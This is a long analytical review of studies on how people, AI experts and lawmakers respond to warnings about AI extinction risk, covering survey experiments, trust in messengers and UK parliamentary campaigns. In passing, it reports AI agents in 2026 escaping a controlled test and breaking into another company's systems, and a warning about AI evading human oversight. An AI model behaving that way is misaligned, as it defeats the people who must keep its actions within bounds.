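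The immediate retest also inflates the figures, because people who list AI right after watching a video about it may forget it within days. The Observatory didn't check whether the effect lasted, but cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects do. The sample is another problem, because the Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A reader commented under the Observatory's summary that Prolific samples are unusually liberal and educated unless researchers reweight them.

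The conversion rates were also high because few people had thought of AI beforehand. In December 2022, only 7% of American participants put AI on their first list, so almost everyone could still become a convert by adding it. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI in answer to the same open question rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents escaping control. The same video would probably convert fewer people today, because those who already rank AI first cannot rank it higher.

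The latest rise of ten points is more than chance would explain if the earlier survey had 300 participants, as the latest one did. This is some evidence that AI danger came to people's minds more easily in 2026, even though poll results on AI's harms changed little in September. The Observatory calls the measure rough and puts little weight on the 34%, partly because some respondents clearly don't take the questions seriously.

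People in the ten surveys also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers coded a rise in a person's estimate as an effect, and a fall or no change as no effect. This overstates the number of people affected if answers vary for no particular reason, because a chance rise from 10% to 15% counts as an effect, while a chance fall is not subtracted from the total.

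People's answers do drift when a question is repeated, as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, shows. The study asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, showed each person one argument for AI risk, and then asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average answer rose by about 1.3 points. The Observatory's coding would record this as a success rate of 20%. But if the 175 or so people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would still appear about 7% of the time.

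AI Impacts found its own results confusing. One of its eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts told participants that they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then gave them an argument only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. So people's ratings of how compelling an argument is are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, and some participants may hardly have read the arguments. Participants also changed their estimates more, in both directions, when they answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

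In AI Impacts' first, much smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. After AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Sceptics often answer a public warning, as President Trump did in September, so an experiment that shows people only the warning probably overstates its effect outside the laboratory.

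The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who believed 11% and learned that experts say 5% would have a good reason to lower their estimate. An AI system that honestly gave a low but serious probability of disaster could reassure people in the same way.

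In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts on AI risk. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked them directly whether the text had changed their views, and offered three answers for "more" and only one for "less". Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Graham and Coppock found that this kind of direct question identifies the direction of an effect no better than chance. The wording of the question probably explains most of the difference between Wilson's 79% and AI Impacts' 20%.

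### Newcomers and experts

A warning may work best on people who have never heard the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

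Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The average estimate rose from about 50% to 57%. People who said they had known only a little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
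| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern is plausible, since a newcomer has more to learn in an hour. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views had just changed may have decided that they had known very little before, which would produce the same pattern even if newcomers did not really differ from the rest. The fall among experts amounts to two people.

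The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it was not representative of the public, or even of Harvard. Before Soares spoke, the typical answer was already around 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to an almost identical question. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was 93% before the talk and 96% afterwards. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement.

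Many attendees were also missing from the analysis. About 180 people came, and 40 of them filled in the first form but not the second. Some of those 40 may have left early because they were unimpressed. If so, the average rose partly because fewer sceptics filled in the second form. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two authors, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the exercise, though his dual role is no reason to doubt the numbers.

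At the Harvard event, Kestin also raised objections, but estimates still went up. One possible reason for the difference from AI Impacts' result on counterarguments is that Soares was there to answer them. A chatbot can also answer objections, unlike a recorded warning, so conversation may suit an AI better than broadcasting. The studies in which people talk with a persuasive AI test this more directly.

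AI experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the readings had about the same effect.

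The survey is too small to show that experts hold robust worldviews and resist changing them, as Field infers from this result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and groups that small can reliably reveal only a large effect. About 10% of the experts Field emailed took part. They may also have already known these arguments, so a five-minute passage would have given them no new reason to change their minds.

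Field also found that the experts least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research were the least concerned, and suggests that this unfamiliarity causes some of their scepticism. That would fit the Harvard table, where people who knew little changed their views most. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. If Field is right, the general public should be easier to persuade than AI engineers.

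### From belief to action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, wanted to know which messages would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The order varied somewhat by age, and existential risk came fourth out of six among 18 to 24-year-olds.

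This result can be consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines changed people's beliefs, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared the beliefs of people who had read about extinction with those of people who had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about jobs and children, and asked which was more compelling. Suppose that nobody would write to their representative without a message, that 2 people in 100 would write after a message about extinction, and that 5 in 100 would write after a message about children. The extinction message would then be effective, but less so than the message about children.

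A best-and-worst ranking cannot show whether a message moves people to act. Respondents who pick a best message must also pick a worst one, so some theme has to finish last even if all six would lead many people to write to their representatives. Equally, the top theme might move nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they say that existential risk fails to mobilise people. Their data show that people find it less compelling than the alternatives.

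The researchers also did not observe anyone signing a petition. Participants who chose the message most likely to make them act were predicting their own behavior, and their choices may mostly reflect which subjects they already cared about. AI Impacts' placebo test gives reason for caution, because people found an argument about music compelling without changing their estimates much. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the paper's recommendation of jobs as a theme for political campaigns.

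UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave some of 2,440 American adults a forecast that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates were generally no more effective than later ones. Job loss was the theme that did best in the ranking, yet when researchers tested it against a control group, it showed the same gap between worry and support for policy as extinction did.

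Other experiments did find an effect on support for policy. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, the article on AI's dangers raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of its effect on beliefs about AI's impact. Most Americans already want regulation, so support may have had less room to rise. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the frightening one increased support for a six-month pause more than the other two did.

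Johanna's results also suggest that a warning needs more than fear. The hopeful article did at least as well as the frightening one at raising support for regulation, although it raised risk estimates less. Johanna attributes this partly to the fact that readers found the hopeful article more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. This fits the advice from disaster research that a warning should include a recommended action. Someone who is convinced that AI may kill everyone but can't think of anything that would help has no particular reason to support a policy. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than the tone could have made the difference.

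Trippenbach and colleagues instead argue that extinction ranked last because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first reason is doubtful because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they ranked above existential risk. Johanna's frightened readers did not avoid the subject either. They said they were slightly more likely than the control group to read about the risks and discuss them in the next six months.

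There is more evidence for the third reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Searches at least show what people do, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the stories caused the rise. The agents that escaped control in the summer of 2026 may also have made loss of control feel less abstract, but nobody has repeated the ranking since.

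The following table lists the steps that each study measured and what each one used as a comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who read nothing | Belief |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | People who read a definition of AI | Belief, policy |
| Johanna | Control group | Belief, worry, policy, intention to act |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | Control group | Worry, policy |
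| Existential Risk Observatory | Same people beforehand | Belief, worry |
| AI Impacts | Same people beforehand, and a placebo | Belief |
| Wilson | People's own view of how they had changed | Worry, policy |
| Kestin and Soares | Same people beforehand | Belief, policy priority |
| Field | Same people beforehand, and a neutral article | Belief |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on other themes | Predicted action |

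None of these studies measured whether people would notice a warning, and none went back to the participants later, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring action by including an item on signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report the result in their main text. A better test would randomly assign people to a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or no warning, offer everyone a real petition, and contact them again a month later.

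No experiment has tested this yet, but the most likely account is that a warning loses force at each step. Messages about extinction change some people's views of what AI could do, but they change fewer people's views of what the government should do. If an AI system warned only that machines might escape human control, its warning would lose force in the same way, even before anyone considered whether to trust it. The warning would probably be more effective if it also named a policy and gave people a reason to think the policy would work.

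## Which human messengers are believed about AI risk

Most of the experiments on AI risk messages used an article or an argument and paid little attention to who was speaking. The most prominent real warnings of September 2026 came from people who worked, or had worked, at AI companies. There is plenty of evidence on whom the public says it trusts about AI, but much less on whether that trust changes how people respond to a warning.

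### Trusted and untrusted sources

In their classic 1951 study of source credibility, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people considered the same content more credible from an expert than from an untrustworthy source. Huschens and colleagues recount that this gap faded as the untrustworthy source's message gained credibility over time, because people remembered the message but forgot who had said it. Hovland and Weiss called this the sleeper effect.

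If people forget who gave a warning about AI sooner than they forget the warning itself, a distrusted messenger may eventually persuade more people than a survey taken on the day would suggest. A listener might dismiss a radio interview with the head of an AI company as salesmanship, and a month later remember only having heard that AI systems could escape human control.

But later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. When Kumkale and Albarracín combined the results of many experiments in 2004, they found it mainly under particular conditions, such as when people learned that a source was unreliable only after taking in the message. Broadcasters usually introduce the speaker first, so Ruth may pay too little attention to remember the warning later. The speaker's identity can also be the most memorable part of a warning about AI. Hubinger's estimate that AI might kill everyone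 was striking largely because he worked at Anthropic.

Hovland and Weiss also compared sources at opposite extremes of credibility. Most people who warn about AI fall between those extremes, so the choice of messenger may matter less for AI than it did in their 1951 study.

### Experiments that vary the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which they randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI and the environment, or to read nothing. Some texts described how AI can save energy and others how much energy it uses, and each came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

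People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 points when it came from a news outlet. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. Changing the text therefore shifted the rating by about 50 points, compared with two at most for changing the messenger. The messenger mattered for only one of the study's many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it, and one such result among so many could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the framing of the message had a substantial effect and four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness did about equally well.

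This was a fairly weak test of whether the messenger matters, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on the same authority. Neither messenger had an obvious stake in AI, either. The policy results also leave more room for a difference between the two. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points overall but by 7.6 points when a scientist was speaking, so the news version must have raised it by less. That gap could be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for scientists.

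Few experiments seem to have varied who warns people about the dangers of AI. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes one from April 2026. Each of 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about a risk from AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post appeared to come from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants then rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI.

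The dataset contains raw answers but no findings. With about 106 people per source, it could reveal only fairly large differences. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.3, the study would reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more between two sources.

Field tested warnings by Russell, Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy on AI experts, and all three had about the same effect. But each author made a different argument, so the test can't show whether a respected name made up for a weak argument. A proper test would keep the text the same and change only whether it was attributed to a professor, a company head, a senator, a bishop or a former employee. There is hardly any evidence on senators, bishops or former employees, although a former employee, Coxon, gave one of the best-known warnings of September.

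### Whom the public trusts on AI

Opinion polls on trust are weaker evidence because they measure trust in messengers in general, not belief in a particular warning. Leaders of AI companies consistently rank near the bottom in these polls. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", and 3% said they had a lot.

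This distrust isn't new. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But the question was about whether companies should regulate themselves, and a voter could oppose that and still believe an executive who warned that AI was dangerous.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. 69% chose either international bodies or AI researchers at universities or non-profits. Far fewer chose companies or their leaders. The 69% combines several kinds of messenger, so it doesn't show how many people trust any one of them. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, so this result suits it.

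Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a more detailed report of the same survey, adds that one in five adults trusted nobody. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%) and those very concerned about its long-term impact (30%). Campaigners therefore can't assume that the most worried people will be the most willing to listen. Unusually, people who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

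Scientists have a similar lead in surveys on other subjects. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74% of respondents trusted scientists to inform them about innovations, compared with 51% for chief executives, 47% for journalists and 45% for government leaders (Fortune, 2024). Among respondents whom Edelman (2026) calls insular, meaning wary of people unlike themselves, 74% trusted scientists, 48% chief executives and 43% government leaders. One explanation in the Fortune article is that people see scientists as relatively independent.

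AI scientists may not benefit as much from this, since many of them work for the companies whose products they discuss. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a 2025 study by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Views of AI scientists were also less politicised, so people in both parties might at least listen to a warning from them. In an American survey from before ChatGPT's release, university scientists were the most trusted group, but only 23.2% of people mostly or very much trusted them to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed, compared with 17.8% for industry scientists and 8.5% for Congress. University scientists therefore led industry scientists by only about five points.

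Scientists also compete with ordinary people for trust. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. According to Fortune (2025), respondents trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI about twice as much as they trusted a chief executive or government leader. This fits what disaster researchers say about milling. If Ruth asked her brother about a professor's warning, his opinion might count for more than the professor's.

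Because people may be more likely to believe messengers like themselves, some have suggested that campaigners should find more varied messengers, since technically minded white men have done most of the warning. If people only listened to messengers like themselves, women should be less worried about AI than men. American surveys have found the opposite, with women more likely to support a pause and regulation and to expect harm. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the idea, but women might have been even more worried if they had heard the warnings from other women, and we can't tell whether that is so by comparing men with women.

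People can distrust a messenger and still agree with the message. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% gave both answers. Some of them are probably worried about AI because they distrust the people building it.

### Warnings from AI companies

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, which was so good at cybersecurity tasks that the company feared criminals would misuse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released a security tool and restricted access to it too.

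Altman was repeating an accusation that journalists had made against OpenAI three years earlier. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*, argues that when a company says its product might wipe out humanity, it is also saying how powerful the product is. He adds that comparing AI with a pandemic makes the danger seem natural, when it comes from the companies' choices, and that talk of extinction distracts from the faults of today's systems. Griffin still considers the danger very real, and thinks people should heed the warning while questioning those who give it.

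Some people also suspect that companies want rules that suit them. A licence that takes fifty lawyers to obtain is a nuisance to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could put a start-up out of business.

The warnings seem to have failed to make the public like chatbots, which is a good reply to the claim that they are marketing. The Fast Company article points to the public's souring view of AI and advises companies to talk about cancer detection and drug discovery instead of doom. But the warnings may still work as marketing to other audiences. A bank that wants to protect itself from hackers may be impressed to hear that a tool is too dangerous for general release, and so may an investor.

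Those who take company warnings at face value argue that people should more readily believe a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest. If a car maker announces that its brakes may fail, drivers have good reason to believe it, because the announcement will reduce its sales. In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported an experiment on this effect. People found a convicted criminal unpersuasive when he argued that the courts should have less power, but about as persuasive as a public prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

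It is much harder to see what an AI company stands to lose from a warning than what a criminal stands to lose from tougher courts, and an admission can even benefit the speaker. Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about oneself before someone else does. The title of a 2024 paper by Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, indicates that the tactic has benefits. A company that expects reporters to discover a danger may therefore have a selfish reason to announce it first. The announcement might still be true, but it would not be against the company's interest.

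The disagreement comes down to how often a company would warn people if there were no danger. A warning's worth as evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(warning | danger is real) / P(warning | danger is not real)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous, and an 80% chance that its maker would warn the public if it were. If she believes warnings are bad for business, she may think the company would issue one only 20% of the time if the system were safe. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a warning should raise her estimate from 10% to about 31%. Her brother agrees with the 10% and 80% figures but thinks fear sells, so he expects a warning 60% of the time even if the system is safe. His likelihood ratio is 1.33, so a warning should raise his estimate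 only to about 13%.

Ruth and her brother have heard the same words, and both have reasoned correctly. More warnings of the same kind won't bring them to agree, because he expects a company that profits from fear to keep issuing them. A warning that clearly goes against the speaker's own interests could change his mind. A company that restricts a product gives up some sales, although scarcity can also make the product more attractive. An employee who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, gives up a job and no longer gains as obviously from the company's reputation for powerful technology. He may have a grievance against his former employer, but that is a different motive from marketing.

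### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A warning from a single company is easier to dismiss as advertising than one signed by both university professors and competing firms.

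In a sample of Americans, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The national poll of voters that Kestin and Soares used for comparison found 70% agreement. These majorities don't show that the signatures persuaded anyone. To test that, a pollster would have to name the signatories to a random half of respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half.

The researchers who found 59% agreement then asked a new sample the same question, and 31% disagreed. The researchers asked those who disagreed why and sorted their answers by theme. Some gave more than one reason.

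| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Most of the people who rejected the statement seem to have objected to what it said. Griffin's complaint about the companies' motives was common among commentators at the time, but distrust of the signatories is not among the recurring reasons for rejecting the statement. This is only weak evidence that the people who rejected it had no objection to the signatories, because the researchers had asked about the statement.

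The most common objection was that other threats are worse, which was partly a result of the statement's wording. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that nuclear war is worse. Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43% to 28%). Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want laws on AI safety, but would count as an opponent of the statement. However, people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and some may have made up this reason on the spot to justify a feeling that the whole thing sounded silly.

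The objection that AI is not a threat yet may be the one that new events could most easily weaken. Many respondents treated it as reason enough, as though a danger that doesn't exist today needs no preparation. Since they were asked, AI agents have escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, so people answering the same question now might give a different mix of reasons.

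A long list of signatures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Agreement among 300 researchers would be impressive if each had examined the question separately, but it would add little to the existing evidence if they had all read the same three papers and sat in the same seminars. The public has no easy way to tell which kind of agreement a list represents, because a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate public debate about AI and most researchers in the field are seldom heard.

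### Why people hesitate to warn

Experts who see a danger don't always say so. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people are reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large disasters. The main reason was fear of blame. If someone warns of a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, it probably won't happen, and they will look like an alarmist who wasted public money.

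In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. The researchers told half that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group.

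Another study separated the probability of a disaster from its expected harm. Some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, at 1 million and 990,000. Yet people facing the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous (3.67 against 3.24). Elected local officials in the United States showed a similar preference for anonymity when the danger was a large but unlikely loss of revenue.

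The study also included 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but major AI risk than of a likely but moderate one, even though they were told to treat the two as equally important to prepare for. These results all concern imagined warnings, and the differences are modest. Someone with a real career at stake might be more afraid to speak out than the results suggest, or feel a stronger duty to.

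Their fear seems justified. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justifiable if the disaster did not happen, even though the person who gave it could not have known. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake. Experts' silence is therefore poor evidence of safety, particularly when the danger is speculative and an expert who spoke up would be the only one.

A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it has overcome a fear of damaging their reputation, because people with a reputation to lose have a reason not to give false alarms. A chatbot has no career to protect, so it can mention a 1% risk of catastrophe to anyone who asks, but its warning is weaker evidence for the same reason.

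People in the studies were much more willing to warn if others had already done so. A joint statement like the one from 2023 may therefore have made it safer for other researchers to speak, an effect that no poll of the public would detect. Anonymous reporting would make speaking safer still, but the audience would know less about the messenger and could not see that anyone had taken a risk.

Experts can also protect their reputations by stating a probability. People who warned of a disaster that didn't happen were blamed less and trusted more if they had said at the start that it was unlikely but worth preparing for. But if the honest figure is low, it can also make the audience less worried, as the argument from expert opinion may have done in the AI Impacts experiment.

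## How policymakers have responded

Officials are in one respect easier to study than the public, because anyone can compare their survey answers with what they do in office. American local officials had come to favour AI regulation by 2023, and more than 100 British lawmakers have since signed a statement that mentions extinction. But by the end of November 2026, neither country had passed its main national bills on AI safety.

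### What officials say they believe

The best survey of officials predates the events of 2026. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022. It asked another 504 the same questions a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
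|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI will be bad for the US between now and 2100 | 35% | 55% |
| AI will be good for the US between now and 2100 | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly real, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points between samples of this size. Its cause is less clear. By the second survey, officials could try a chatbot themselves, but they also answered in May and June 2023, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT mattered but accept that they cannot rule out other influences.

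These officials may not have shared the fears that Coxon and Hubinger later expressed. The survey included 17 questions on AI's effects, from jobs and surveillance to mental health and great power war, but none on extinction or loss of control. Fifty-seven percent of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to decide anything about AI in the next few years, so many of those who wanted rules expected someone else to write them.

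In a small experiment within the survey, Hatz and colleagues asked some officials, chosen at random, to think about children born in their community today who might still be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to that year. Officials who got the prompt were slightly more optimistic, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant (margin −0.03 to 0.27). This suggests that getting officials to think about the distant future isn't enough to worry them. The prompt contained no warning, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to one.

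Legislators who are sincerely concerned about AI may still not support a particular bill. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. They found support for AI policy in both parties, though legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest. They also followed several state bills through debate, and argue that cooperation became harder once AI was tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed and once lawmakers turned to stronger rules. Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey, in which Republicans and Democrats had fairly similar expectations of AI but differed much more over what to do about it.

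### Emails and briefings

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the only large experiment to test how American legislators respond to different messages about AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on the links, registered or attended. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

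These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. The experiment also measured only noticing, the first of the five steps, and in some offices staff rather than the legislator may have clicked. The messages were not about extinction. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, mention one story about competition with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators were about as interested in ethics as in competition, so a warning need not be about the economy to get their attention.

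ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has made the most ambitious attempt to warn legislators about extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who runs many of its UK meetings, says she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. She asked the parliamentarians to sign a short statement that cites the experts who have called preventing extinction a global priority, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

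lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 members of the UK's parliaments had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting did so afterwards. This is weak evidence that the briefings changed minds. The figures come from ControlAI, and lgonza declares a conflict of interest as a member of a group that collaborates with it. Politicians who agree to such a meeting may already be uneasy about AI. Even if all 160 or so meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, so about 47 people must have signed for some other reason.

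ControlAI could test its briefings by inviting randomly chosen politicians first and comparing them with those still waiting. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a similar experiment, in which he gave randomly chosen legislators in one Southern state information about a bill to see whether it changed their positions.

Still, signing a public statement commits a politician to more than answering a pollster anonymously. García Martínez recalls that the first staffers and MPs to see the statement told her nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. But a signatory could have cared mainly about national security, or about holding the government to its promise. García Martínez lists other reasons why interest has grown, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

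She also says that the campaign's message is spreading faster and faster, but the signatures have slowed. ControlAI took about a year to pass 100 signatures in December 2025, or roughly eight a month. It then added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125.

Most of the signatories also lack the power to make rules. lgonza found records of 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary parliamentarians. But ministers decide what the government proposes, and they heard mostly from companies.

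### What governments did in 2026

It is hard to tell whether a warning caused a government to act or only hastened something it would have done anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. If officials cite the warning, that is some evidence that it mattered. But if they had made the same proposal months before the warning, it can't have been the original cause.

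By this standard, the clearest case of a warning that worked came in Britain, well before September. Ken McCallum, the head of the intelligence agency MI5, mentioned in a lecture possible future risks from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate in the House of Lords by asking what the government was doing about AI safety in view of McCallum's warning. The record published by Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that he also thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. The only result was a debate, and Lord Fairfax might have found another occasion for it, since he already had a campaign's help.

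In March, a cross-party group of MPs went further, proposing an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which the House of Commons had not considered by May. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who tabled it, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that ControlAI drew up that bill too, and that private members' bills very rarely become law.

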